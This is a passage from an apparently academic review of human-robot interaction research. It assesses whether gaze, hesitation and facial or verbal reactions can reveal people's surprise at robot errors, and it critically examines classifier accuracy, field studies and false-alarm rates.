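To analyse eye-tracking data, researchers divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the gripper, the robot's face and the parts tray, and work out which area each look falls in. They can then count shifts between areas and calculate the share of time spent looking at each one.

Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one:

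H_t = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i)

Here π_i is the share of looks that fall in area i, and p(j | i) is the probability that a shift away from area i goes to area j. Suppose the worker at the gearbox looks back and forth between only the gripper and the tray. Each look determines the next, so the entropy is zero. If she also looks at the robot's face, and from each of the three areas is equally likely to go to either of the others, the entropy is one bit. If from each area she went to one of the other two nine times out of ten, it would be 0.47 bits.

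Stationary entropy, −Σ_i π_i log₂ π_i, measures how evenly looks are spread across areas, regardless of their order. It is one bit for the worker who divides her looks equally between two areas and 1.58 bits for the one who divides them equally among three. Neither entropy depends on which areas a worker looks at, so one who alternates between the gripper and the robot's face gets the same scores as one who alternates between the gripper and the tray.

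### Looking at the joint that jammed

Aronson and Admoni (2018), in *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, looked for unusual gaze in recordings of 24 people who used a joystick to spear food with a robot arm. In normal operation, people looked almost only at the tip of the tool or at the target. Two departures from this pattern each occurred at least five times. When the arm blocked the view of the target, people moved their heads to see around it. When the arm reached a position where it could not continue, for instance because its elbow was in the way, they looked at the joint causing the trouble.

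The look at the elbow probably does reflect a violated expectation. The person pushed the joystick to lower the tool, and when the tool did not go down, she looked at the part that seemed responsible. A robot could learn from this look which joint to move, which is far more information than an ErrP could provide. The head movement need not involve surprise, since someone whose view is blocked may know exactly why.

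Aronson and Admoni propose that robots learn what normal gaze looks like and treat any large departure from it as a sign of trouble, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. Such a detector would also fire when a friend in the hallway distracts the operator. That would be useful in their example, since the robot should wait until she is ready, but it would not be evidence about her mental model. The 2018 paper presents case studies and does not test a detector.

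In a later proposal, *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2020) suggest that people will look more at an obstacle if they think the robot should be careful around it, and that the robot should then give the obstacle more room. The person may believe that the robot cannot see the obstacle, or may know that it is fragile. Giving it more room is sensible in either case, so the robot would not have to determine the reason.

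### A robot that froze or misplaced a piece

*Gazing at Failure* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 27 people and Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each person solved four tangrams with the robot, taking turns to place seven flat shapes on a printed silhouette. In every puzzle the robot placed three of its pieces correctly and failed with one. In two puzzles it froze for 15 seconds while picking up a piece. In the other two it put a piece in the wrong place, paused for five seconds and then moved it to the correct place.

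The robot failed either early, with its first piece, or late, with its third. It apologised to the first 13 participants after each failure but said nothing about its failures to the other 14. The gaze analysis covers 26 of the 27 participants because one recording failed.

| Measure | During the pause | During the wrong placement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shifts among all areas | Higher than normal | Higher than normal |
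| Number of shifts to the robot's face or torso | Higher than normal | No clear difference from normal |
| Share of time on the robot's face or torso | Higher than normal | No clear difference from normal |
| Transition entropy | Lower than normal | Lower than normal |
| Stationary entropy | No clear difference from normal | Lower than normal |

The numbers of gaze shifts are hard to interpret. The researchers counted shifts from the moment the arm set off until it returned, and the failures made this period 15 or 16.5 seconds longer. A whole puzzle took 191 seconds on average, so a normal move by the robot must have averaged about 44 seconds or less. Someone who looked around at a constant rate would have made at least a third more shifts during a failure than during a normal move.

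People looked at the robot's face and torso more during the pause than during the wrong placement. The extra time cannot explain this difference, because the two failures took about equally long. When people looked away from the gripper during the pause, they looked next at the face or torso about a quarter of the time, compared with 10 to 14 per cent in normal moves and wrong placements.

Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people shifted their gaze more because they were confused and trying to understand what was happening. Yet their gaze seemed more predictable during failures, since transition entropy was highest in normal moves. During a wrong placement, about 60 per cent of looks away from the gripper went to the puzzle, and about 60 per cent of looks away from the puzzle went to the gripper, compared with about half in normal moves. People may have been comparing where the piece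 was with where it belonged. The fall in entropy may be partly a statistical artefact, because entropy calculated from few shifts tends to come out too low, and each person saw 12 normal moves but only two failures of each type.

People looked more at the puzzle during early failures and more at the robot during late ones. This may have had little to do with the failures, because at the first piece the silhouette was still empty and people had to work out where their own pieces would go. The researchers say participants sometimes overlooked the robot's movements for this reason. The apologies had no clear overall effect on gaze. They came after each failure, so any effect would mainly have been on how people watched later failures.

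#### Looking at the right place

When the robot is about to place a piece, a look at the correct slot may show where the person expects the robot to put it. Tabatabaei and colleagues therefore measured the share of their puzzle-viewing time that people spent looking at that slot. It fell from 47 per cent in the first puzzle to 22 per cent in the fourth. During wrong placements it was 41 per cent, so people often looked at the right slot while the robot was using the wrong one.

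A robot could in principle use these looks to decide where to move the piece. The brain signals in the Baxter experiments could not provide this information once there were more than two options. But the average over the four puzzles was 38 per cent, so people looked at the right slot hardly more than usual when the robot went wrong. The looks may indicate what people expect, but their frequency is a poor way to detect the robot's errors.

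The decline over the session is another obstacle. Tabatabaei and colleagues suspect that people became less engaged. People may also have learned that the robot always corrected its own mistakes, and so no longer needed to check where each piece belonged.

After each puzzle, participants rated how predictable the robot was. The study analyses these ratings separately from the gaze data. Comparing the two would show whether the participants whose gaze changed most also found the robot least predictable.

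### Finding a failure without knowing when it began

In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*, the team (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) then trained classifiers on the same recordings, using measures such as the rate of gaze shifts, the share of time spent looking at each area and the two entropies. They trained separate classifiers to distinguish pauses from normal moves and wrong placements from normal moves, and tested them on each person after training them on the other 25.

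Given a failure's starting point and at least its first five seconds, the classifiers were right about 90 per cent of the time for pauses and 80 per cent for wrong placements. They detected about 94 per cent of the pauses and 90 per cent of the wrong placements.

With 12 normal moves for every two failures, a classifier that always answered "no failure" would be right 86 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent accuracy is lower, but the two figures are comparable only if the test data kept the 12-to-2 ratio. The researchers balanced their data with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. They do not specify whether they balanced only the training data or the test data as well.

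The hit rates make it possible to work out both cases.

| Failure and test data | False alarms on normal moves | Balanced accuracy | One alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 12 to 2 | 11% | 92% | 9 |
| Pause, rebalanced | 14% | 90% | 7 |
| Wrong placement, 12 to 2 | 22% | 84% | 4 |
| Wrong placement, rebalanced | 30% | 80% | 3 |

Both classifiers are well above chance in either case. However, the researchers may have created the artificial examples before setting aside the test person's data. If so, some training examples would have blended in that person's own failures, making the results look too good.

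A working robot has no record of when its failure began, so the researchers also tested windows of three, five and ten seconds that moved forward one second at a time. With these windows, the best classifier's accuracy was only about 60 per cent. Another classifier detected the most failures but was right less than half the time.

Much of the drop probably comes from cutting the normal moves into five-second slices. The first test compared part of a failure with complete normal moves, in which people look at several areas as the arm picks up a piece, carries it and puts it down. In a five-second slice, someone may look only at the gripper, much as they might during a failure. The classifiers were trained on complete periods, not on such slices. This also casts some doubt on the 90 per cent, because a classifier could have reached it partly by distinguishing a short stretch of gaze from a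 complete move.

Detection also depends on how long people take to react. The pause was easiest to detect in windows covering roughly the third to the eighth second after it began. In the first second, a frozen robot looks the same as a slow one. A wrong placement was easiest to detect between about one and six seconds after the arm set off for the wrong slot.

In a typical five-second window during the pause, the classifiers detected the failure for about 70 per cent of people. If overall accuracy was about 60 per cent, they must have raised a false alarm in at least 40 per cent of normal windows. One alarm then multiplies the odds of a failure by less than two, about as much as the weak decoder in the door example. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different classifiers, but it is much closer to what a robot could achieve in use than the factor of seven to nine.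 Training on short windows from the start might recover some of the loss.

*REPAIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting and recovering from robot errors, includes a separate task in which models use a person's facial movements, head position and gaze to estimate when their behaviour changed in response to a failure. The benchmark defines the correct answer as the moment the robot finishes its failed response. But someone with a clear expectation may react before the robot has finished, as some people did in the pipe-sorting study, and the benchmark would then count an accurate detection as too early.

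### Surprise or just a different movement

A robot that fails usually moves differently, and people's eyes tend to follow it. If the arm goes to the wrong slot, people will look there whether or not they are surprised. A detector that learns to link this gaze pattern with failure would be detecting the arm's position, which is already available to the robot.

The pause avoids part of this problem because nothing moves. But people with nothing to watch for 15 seconds may look at the robot's face out of boredom, and they might do the same if the robot had announced the pause. The wrong placement is a better test of whether people noticed a mismatch with their expectations, and in that case the share of time they spent looking at each area did not clearly change.

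Severitt et al. come closer to separating the person's reaction from the robot's movement. Their participants used a robot arm in virtual reality and had to stop it when it was about to make an error. Eye movements differed according to whether the person recognised the error. A classifier using eye-tracking data predicted with 86 to 90 per cent accuracy when someone intended to stop the arm before a possible collision. This links eye movements to the person's judgement, though preparing to give the stop command may itself have changed where people looked.

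Other evidence suggests that gaze depends on beliefs about the robot. The *Research Digest* of Pupil Labs, a company that makes eye trackers, describes experiments in which a robot displayed eyes that looked towards its next target. When the eyes began to mislead people, they looked less at the display and more at the moving arm, probably because their mental model of the robot had changed and they no longer believed the eyes would show where the arm was going.

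Researchers can also measure people's predictions directly from their gaze. In Su, Bezdek and colleagues' *Predictive looking and predictive looking errors in everyday activities*, students watched films of people doing ordinary tasks, and the researchers could predict from the students' gaze where the actor's hands would be up to nine seconds later. When gaze predicted the hands' position poorly, the students had presumably expected something else. With a robot arm, the same method could show that the worker was looking at the bearings before the gripper reached the shafts. The method would require the person to look ahead, which people did less and less over the four tangrams.

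A follow-up to the tangram experiment suggests a way to test whether gaze reflects surprise. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. Some participants saw the same failure all three times, while others saw a different one each time. Ratings of trust and intelligence fell less when the robot repeated the same failure.

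Suppose researchers compared participants' gaze during the third puzzle in which the robot failed, when it froze for everyone. Half the participants would have seen it freeze twice before, and the other half would have seen two other failures. If gaze reflects surprise, it should change less in those who had already seen the robot freeze. If people simply look around whenever the arm stops, gaze should change by about the same amount in both groups.

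#### People who watch differently

*Attune* (2026) is a tool that helps robot operators annotate their own gaze and explain why they shifted it. Some operators concentrated on a few camera views and others spread their attention widely, so the study recommends calibrating for each person. It does not try to determine whether a given shift came from the task or from something eye-catching. The explanations also have limits, since one participant found it harder to recall the reasons for a shift while concentrating on speaking.

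*Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) tested a robot that was supposed to turn to the next page of a task when the person looked at it. This worked less than half the time for four of the 17 participants. Glasses and reflected sunlight interfered with the camera, and three people rarely looked back at the robot's face. A detector that relied on looks towards the robot would be unlikely to detect surprise in those three people.

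People also look at robots to start joint work. *Gaze Detection and Analysis for Initiating Joint Activity in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) found that workers looked at an industrial robot to cue the start of a joint step, although nobody had told them to. A robot that treated every look as a sign of error would stop when the person wanted it to help.

### Waiting for the robot to go on

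Hesitation includes late responses, slowed or frozen movements, and filled pauses such as "uh". There is much less evidence on hesitation than on gaze, and few studies measure it after a robot does something unexpected.

The best example comes from *It Gets Worse Before it Gets Better*, for which Jensen, Fischer and colleagues (2017) filmed 36 people assembling a children's stool with a robot that fetched the four legs one at a time. After lifting a leg, the robot waited for the person to indicate where to deliver it. In the paper's transcript, the robot made no mistake, but the person took 0.9 seconds to respond the first time, 5.9 seconds the second time, and 1.7 seconds the third and fourth times.

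Jensen and colleagues argue that the person expected the robot to have learned from the first handover, and so waited for it to continue by itself. The paper reports that almost all the participants made this assumption. The robot behaved the same way each time, and someone who was slow because the task was unfamiliar should have been slowest at the first leg. The long second delay therefore points to a belief that the robot learns from one round to the next, which is more specific than anything a decoder extracted from the EEG or facial recordings.

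However, the inference depends on knowing the whole sequence. A 5.9-second delay by itself could mean that the person was busy, and a robot that interpreted it that way would keep waiting too. Jensen and colleagues also publish only one participant's timings and give no statistical test. Their method, conversation analysis, relies on close interpretation of individual exchanges, so it is better suited to discovering an expectation than to measuring how common it is.

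#### Slow and frozen hands

*A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) counts a person as hesitating when their hand moves slowly during an unfinished step of joint work with a robot. To assess workload, the framework uses a score equal to the time spent hesitating divided by the total time in valid collaboration. The hesitation time includes waiting for the robot, so a slow robot would raise the score of someone who was not surprised.

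*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023) measured how long people waited before reaching for a goal in a game they played with three types of robot. They waited longer with a "reactive" robot than with a "proactive" or a "naive" one. The paper uses the delay to measure the mental effort of choosing a goal. People may also have waited because they were unsure what the robot would do, but the delay came before their own action and was not tied to a particular surprising act by the robot.

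People can also stop a hand out of politeness. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which describes a dataset of hesitant movements that dancers taught to a robot, points out that people use hesitation to negotiate who goes first. When two people reach for the same thing, their hesitation has a characteristic pattern of acceleration. The worker whose hand stops near the gripper may therefore be letting the robot go first. Similarly, people who freeze or lean in near a robot in public may have several reasons.

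Whole-body responses seem to vary even more. In *Human Responses to Failure and Task Pace in Construction Human-Robot Collaboration*, 11 people supervised a robot that drew lines. The robot's failure rate and speed affected the thoughts and feelings they reported, but their body movements, measured from video, varied from person to person. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a consistent but modest effect.

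There is even less evidence on filled pauses. *RFM-HRI* cites a review by Bremers and colleagues as showing that hesitation markers and changes in speaking rate can help distinguish failed interactions from successful ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that Kontogiorgos and colleagues found people used more words and longer utterances when a robot failed. But none of the experiments described here counted "uh" and "um" separately after a robot did something unexpected. Someone working silently would also produce no filled pauses to count.

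### Hesitating over the task

Most attempts to detect hesitation or confusion concern people who do not know what to do next. In Joundi, Durnez and colleagues' *Towards Automated Hesitation Detection During Support-System Enhanced Industrial Assembly*, 27 people assembled objects in virtual reality with parts that a robot arm handed to them. The arm sometimes held the part over the right place with the right rotation, sometimes held it over the right place with the wrong rotation, and sometimes gave no hint about either.

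The researchers counted looks back at the instruction screen as a sign of hesitation. People looked back most when the arm gave no hint and least when it gave full help. They looked back slightly more when the part was wrongly rotated than when they had full help. The wrong rotation comes closest to a robot error, but the extra looks may only mean that people needed the screen to find the right rotation. The number of looks also correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how easy a step was (−0.22). Joundi and colleagues mention frozen hands and heads as other signs of hesitation but did not measure them.

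*Uh, This One?* (Stiber, Bohus and Andrist) defines confusion as being stuck and needing help with a physical task. In the study, simple models using gaze, head position and hand movements detected confusion about as well as deep networks that processed the full video, even in tasks the models were not trained on. An assistant could use such a model to decide when to offer help, but not to conclude that a robot had confused the person, because the definition covers being stuck for any reason.

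People's own mistakes also affect their gaze. *Gazing Into Missteps* (2024) used gaze to detect errors in videos of people doing skilled tasks. The method worked better on actions that volunteers rated as hard to do without looking. It also seems to work better for novices, who probably rely more on their eyes. A new worker beside a robot is likely to make mistakes, and a gaze detector could easily misclassify them as the robot's.

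#### Using gaze to decide what to explain

Gaze direction may help to separate the two kinds of confusion. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, Wachowiak and colleagues found in research on virtual cooking that people concentrate their gaze on their partner when the partner fails and spread their gaze more evenly when work is going well. In the same research, people confused about the task looked more at their surroundings.

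*Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* trained classifiers to make this distinction. The best classifier used windows of three to five seconds and updated its prediction frequently. Gaze contributed more to its accuracy than information about the state of the task. These windows are about as long as the shorter ones in the tangram study, so short windows may not be why that study's detector performed so poorly.

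A robot's explanation of its failure can itself confuse people. *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (2025) uses people's behaviour after a failure to predict whether the explanation will confuse them, with the aim of adapting it before the robot gives it. The robot would then only have to predict whether a particular explanation would work, without reconstructing the person's whole mental model.

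Whether a person looks at the robot is still an imperfect guide to the cause of their confusion. The gearbox worker who is surprised to see the arm pick up a shaft may look at the tray to check whether any bearings are left, but she would also look there if she had forgotten which part she needed. Researchers could separate the two causes by independently varying how hard the person's next step is and how predictable the robot's action is, and recording gaze and hand movements. A pause that grew longer only when the next step was hard would reflect the task, while one that grew longer after an unpredictable action, even when the next step was easy, would be evidence about the person's mental model of the robot.

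## Live systems tested with users and in public

In most of the face and gaze studies, people's reactions had no effect on what the robot did. In 2025, Stiber, Taylor and Huang tested a robot arm that responds to people's reactions while it works. Their experiment had 28 participants and used an assembly task and a packing task. Some participants worked with the new system, and the others worked with a comparison system that relied on them to report errors, as is usual today.

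### A robot arm that stops and asks

The system monitors facial action units and speech. When either suggests an error, the system raises a flag and checks the robot's recent motion, since a reaction is less likely to be about an arm that has been still. The arm then pauses, and the robot asks a question that does not presuppose a mistake. The person's answer confirms or dismisses the error and adjusts the threshold for later flags, so the detector can adapt to people whose faces move a lot or very little.

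The motion check would not have prevented the pasta-box detector's false alarms, which were reactions to other things the arm did. Asking the person can deal with these reactions, but it interrupts them. It also helps in the door case, where a single detection could not distinguish a false belief from a violated preference. The system only needs the person's face to tell when to ask, because the person can explain the rest in words.

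| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in detecting an error, new system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Average delay, reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors the new system caught from implicit reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |

The new system saved about two seconds in each task, but implicit reactions revealed fewer than two in five errors in assembly and just over half in packing. The system therefore still depended heavily on people speaking up.

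People also reported errors sooner with the new system than with the comparison system, and implicit detection in packing was no faster than their reports. Part of the gain may have come from a change in people's behaviour, since someone who has seen the robot stop and ask may be more willing to tell it about the next mistake.

But the same pattern could appear even if nobody behaved differently. Suppose a person takes four seconds to report half of the errors and nine seconds to report the rest, an average of 6.5 (these numbers are invented). A detector that always fires after five seconds would pre-empt only the slow reports. The remaining reports would average four seconds, faster than before and faster than the detector. The overall delay would fall to 4.5 seconds, entirely because of the detector. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the system ignore a random share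 of its flags and measuring how quickly people report those errors.

Users rated the new system more favourably than the comparison system, but they may have liked a robot that stops to ask, regardless of how it decides when to ask. A stricter comparison would use a robot that asks the same question at random times.

### A coach that detected no problems

An earlier live system was more prone to missing problems than to raising false alarms. *VITA* (2023) describes a small humanoid robot that led 17 employees of a technology company through well-being exercises in weekly sessions of about ten minutes for four weeks. A detector monitored their faces and voices for "interaction ruptures", moments when a person showed awkwardness or reacted to a mistake by the robot. The designers chose the version whose alarms were most often correct, because a human coach had advised them that unnecessary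 repairs would be damaging. In tests on older recordings, 81 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it caught 53 per cent of ruptures.

The detector found no ruptures during the four weeks. The paper calls this promising, but some participants complained in interviews that the robot interrupted them or took too long to answer. A detector that catches 53 per cent of ruptures would miss five in a row only about 2 per cent of the time, if the misses were independent. Either there were hardly any ruptures, or the detector performed much worse than in the tests. The second explanation is plausible because the detector had learned from people talking to a coach with a fixed script, whereas the new coach used a language model to respond to what participants said.

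The coach also used reactions to learn when to summarise, ask a follow-up question or move on to a new topic. Its reward combined how long the person spoke with how positive their face looked compared with their usual expression. The average reward rose between the second and fourth weeks, which the paper attributes to people speaking for longer. The coach may have learned to choose better responses, but people may also have grown used to it, as several said they had become more relaxed with it. All 17 participants used the version that learned, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the increase came from familiarity.

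### A coffee robot in a university hallway

The coffee-robot study, *Signal or 'Noise'*, gave people much more freedom. For about three weeks, a robot arm made coffee for six hours a day in a university hallway, usually with no researcher present. Customers ordered on a touch screen and could watch, talk, film, walk away or try to help. The arm sometimes made one of four programmed errors, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, and then corrected it. It also made unplanned errors, which it did not correct automatically.

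The researchers analysed 39 interactions with 49 people, including 13 interactions with groups of two to seven. There were 43 errors across 25 of the interactions. The robot did not talk or use people's reactions, so the study shows what reactions would be available to a detector but does not test how well one performs.

Participants reacted to all but one of the errors (97.67 per cent). Reaction time was measured from the first moment at which a participant could have recognised the error, as judged from the video. It averaged 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. If nobody reacted before the error was judged recognisable, at least one reaction must have taken almost a minute and a half. In the pasta-box study, by contrast, faces began to change half a second after the drop.

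Some errors only become obvious later. A missing capsule is easy to overlook, and one customer remarked on the hot water only when the order arrived. A robot that attributed this reaction to its latest movement would mistake the delivery for the error. Long delays also make the 97.67 per cent figure harder to interpret, because the coders had to judge from the video what each reaction was about, and a longer delay leaves more events that could have caused it.

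| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The two columns have different denominators, so they are not a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The first reaction to an error lasted 9.48 seconds on average, while an interaction lasted 5.43 minutes, and a single smile at any point outside the errors was enough to count. If smiles occurred at random, a 62 per cent chance of at least one in 5.43 minutes would mean about a 3 per cent chance in any ten seconds. The true chance is probably higher, since some people smile far more than others. Still, smiles may well have been more common just after errors than at other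 times, even though the two percentages are almost equal.

In the 39 interactions, people grimaced and froze only during errors, so either reaction would be a good sign that something had gone wrong. But people grimaced at only nine of the 43 errors and froze at six, so a detector relying on these two reactions would have caught at most 15, about a third. In recordings of four other robots, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) also noticed people standing still when errors began, but did not count how often (*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*).

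Customers often helped the robot during errors and never at other times. Helping is a deliberate act, however, and it sometimes caused further errors, because the robot could not recognise the help and some customers did not realise they were doing the wrong thing. A customer who puts a cup under the machine for the robot may believe the robot will see it there, and that belief would make the robot's next movement surprising.

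### Expecting the robot to fail

Some customers also mistook the arm's hard pull on the capsule dispenser for an error, as with the tight grip and the two cups. Even a perfect surprise detector would have flagged these actions, and the robot would have done better to explain them than to change them.

People also seemed surprised when the robot succeeded. Of the seven people who came back for further interactions, three reacted when the robot correctly performed a step it had got wrong before. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. People who ordered several cups in a single visit reacted too, when the robot made an error with the first cup but got the same step right with the second.

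These reactions are better evidence about mental models than most reactions to errors. The arm was doing what its designers intended, so neither a fault nor an odd movement can explain the reactions. The most likely cause is the customers' memory of the earlier failure.

The customers may not have been sure that the robot would fail again, though. Someone who gave it an even chance might also have watched that step closely and been pleased when it worked. Three people is a very small sample, and customers leaned in and smiled at many other moments. A fairer test would compare reactions to the step succeeding between people who had seen it fail and people who had not, using coders who did not know who had seen the failure.

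Expectations of failure may also be short-lived. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet on either the robot or a fair coin toss, with two dollars of their pay at stake. The bets reveal beliefs without a questionnaire, but they show only whether a person thinks the robot is more or less reliable than a coin. A success right after a failure had the same effect on the bets as a success with no failure before it. If coffee customers changed their minds as readily, only the first success after a failure would surprise them.

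#### Reactions that grow as the outcome becomes clearer

Surprise is a weaker explanation for how people reacted to the consequences of an error. The coffee robot did not immediately recover from 22 of its errors, and 14 of these drew further reactions as it carried on. In nine of those cases, the reactions became more explicit. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule, went through the motions of loading it into the machine, and brewed plain water. A participant who had seen the capsule fall doubted that the machine would brew without it.

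*Signal or 'Noise'* interprets the growing reactions as a sign of a widening gap between the person's mental model and what the robot was doing. But someone who has watched the capsule fall has good reason to expect a bad drink, so a stronger reaction when it arrives may be annoyance rather than surprise. Or they may be surprised that the robot didn't detect that its gripper was empty, in which case their false belief is about what the robot can sense.

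Repeated errors led some people to predict failure openly. One said they were "just waiting for it" to pick something up and drop it. Participants stepped in to help in nine of the 13 interactions with more than one error and disengaged in six, for instance by looking at a phone or walking away. Someone who has given up on the robot has a clear mental model of it but may not react when it fails again.

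Giuliani and colleagues describe a case in which a person's reaction changed while the robot's behaviour stayed the same. A robot bartender kept asking a customer for his order because it could not understand him. Another man in the group smiled and sometimes laughed as he watched. The experimenter then announced a system fault. The robot kept asking, but the man watching stopped smiling and kept looking at the experimenter. He may have changed his mind about why the robot was repeating itself, although the interruption alone could have ended the joke. This could be a useful experiment if it were repeated with more people and compared with an interruption that gave no explanation.

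### Companions, phones and novelty

Customers in groups told the researchers much more about what they thought of the coffee robot than lone customers did. After 22 of the 23 errors that groups saw, people said more than that something was wrong. Lone customers did so after three of 20. Some of these remarks revealed beliefs that no facial movement could convey. One person said the robot had probably detected that there was nothing there. Another did not trust it because it had picked up the capsule first, whereas they would have started with the cup. In terms of planning theory, this customer described, unprompted, a difference between M_R and M_H in the order of two steps.

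Groups made 2.81 informative remarks a minute and 4.18 irrelevant ones, compared with 0.20 and 0.10 for people on their own. A robot listening to a group would therefore pick up about 14 times as many informative remarks but about 42 times as many irrelevant ones.

Giuliani and colleagues found a similar effect on facial reactions in 578 error situations from 201 videos. People in groups smiled 0.71 times per error situation, compared with 0.37 for people alone with a robot, and laughed 0.30 times, compared with 0.05. Laughter was also much more common when people could see the experimenter. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that people show these signals mainly when other people are present because they do not see a robot as a partner that can interpret them. However, the groups and the lone users mostly had different robots and tasks, which may account for some of the difference. If the suggestion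 is right, a worker alone with a robot arm would show far fewer reactions that a camera could detect than a participant in a laboratory study with an experimenter in view.

*Signal or 'Noise'* proposes giving more weight to signals that several group members share. This would help filter out one person's private joke, but the members' reactions are not independent, because one person's laugh can set off the others. Three independent detections by the good decoder in the door example would multiply the odds of a surprise by 512. If two of the three people laughed only because the first did, the correct factor would be eight. The order of the reactions might help, since the first person to react is the most likely to have been reacting to the robot.

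#### Working out whose reaction it is

*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a later coffee robot from the same university, a talking robot that served 108 customers over 12 days. Keeping track of people in public is hard for it. Its software classifies the expression on the largest face in view, which may belong to a friend or a passer-by, and passes the result to the language model that writes the robot's replies. The robot also cannot identify who is speaking, and treats any speech it accepts as the customer's.

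The system was supposed to recognise returning customers by the email addresses they typed in, but this was unreliable, and Pineda and colleagues had to identify them afterwards from video. A robot that tracks people's mental models would need to recognise returning users reliably, because it could interpret "oh it worked this time" only if it had a record of what that person had seen the last time.

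At the first coffee robot, people filmed it in 44 per cent of interactions and used their phones for other things in 38 per cent. A phone can hide the face from the camera. A customer reading messages may also miss an error or notice it late, and late noticing could explain some of the very long reaction times.

Some of the reactions came from novelty, as people clapped, smiled and gave thumbs up at a machine they had never seen before. Five of the seven returning customers stopped filming it, and three became less engaged. This makes it unclear when to observe expectation violations. New customers watch closely but have only a vague idea of what the robot will do, so their reactions are weak evidence of specific beliefs, while regular customers have clearer expectations but may no longer be watching.

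### Telling people that the robot knows

Once a robot has detected a reaction, it has to decide what to say. In their experiment with repeated failures in tangram puzzles, Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied how much the robot appeared to know about its own mistakes. After each freeze, misplaced piece or failed grip, the unaware robot carried on in silence. The partly aware robot said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes needed. The fully aware robot named its mistake, apologised, and corrected the problem if it was a misplaced piece or a failed grip.

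The researchers scripted all of these responses and used no detector. But the partly aware robot is a good stand-in for one that relies on surprise signals, because such a robot could truthfully say little more than "something might have gone wrong."

People rated their trust in the robot at 6.66 out of seven on average after a flawless first puzzle, and at 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it more if it was partly or fully aware than if it was unaware. The difference between partial and full awareness was not significant. Ratings of the robot's intelligence followed the same pattern after a failed grip, but after a misplaced piece, only the fully aware robot was rated clearly higher than the unaware one.

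This is encouraging for surprise detection because it suggests that a robot can keep much of people's trust without knowing exactly what it did wrong. However, both aware robots apologised and the unaware one did not, so the apology may explain some of the difference in trust. Testing a robot that apologised without mentioning a mistake, or mentioned one without apologising, would help to separate the effect of the apology from the effect of showing awareness.

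In written comments, participants disagreed about the partly aware robot. One was more sympathetic and willing to help because the robot had asked, while another objected that it should have noticed the problem and fixed it without help. The unaware robot left some people unsure whether to step in. One person said that a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". That person was presumably surprised, but began to doubt their understanding of the puzzle rather than of the robot. A detector could not have distinguished this doubt from a loss of confidence in the robot. The robot would have removed the doubt by admitting its mistake.

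Awareness made no significant difference when the robot froze, so the comparisons by Tabatabaei and colleagues do not establish their claim that acknowledging the freeze lowered people's ratings. Some participants thought the robot was processing or needed more time. Explaining that a technical issue had caused the freeze would correct that belief, but it would also reveal a failure they had not noticed. A robot that explains itself only after a person reacts would usually avoid this, as long as the person was reacting to the pause.

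People also trusted the robot less after a failure if the previous failure had been a harmless freeze rather than a misplaced piece or a failed grip. Tabatabaei and colleagues explain that someone who has seen only a short pause has little reason to expect anything worse. This is plausible, but it implies that a severe failure should be especially damaging after a mild one, and the test for that combination was not significant.

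Every apology in the experiment followed a real failure. A robot that relied on a detector would sometimes apologise for a move it had made correctly, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to that. They might ignore the apology or start looking for a mistake the robot hadn't made.

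## False alarms, noise and delay in continuous use

How often a robot would apologise for a correct move depends on its decoder, but even more on how often the robot surprises people. The good decoder from the door example fires on 80 per cent of surprising actions and 10 per cent of all others. In many laboratory designs, about 30 per cent of the robot's actions are unexpected. Out of 1,000 actions, the decoder would then fire on 240 of the 300 surprising ones and 70 of the other 700, so 77 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

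Now suppose the same robot works in a factory and surprises people with one action in a hundred. The decoder fires on eight of the ten surprises and on 99 of the other 990 actions, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate,

share of alarms that are correct = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

| Surprising actions | Correct alarms per 1,000 actions | False alarms per 1,000 actions | Share of alarms that are correct |
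|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

The decoder's balanced accuracy is 85 per cent in every row. At the door, one detection raised the probability of a false belief from 50 to 89 per cent, but it would raise a probability of 1 per cent to only 7 per cent. Even with the orthosis decoder, by far the most accurate of the EEG decoders, only about 55 per cent of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1 per cent.

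A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are correct. If it cut the hit rate to 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent (invented figures), about a third of the alarms would be correct, but the robot would miss half of the surprises.

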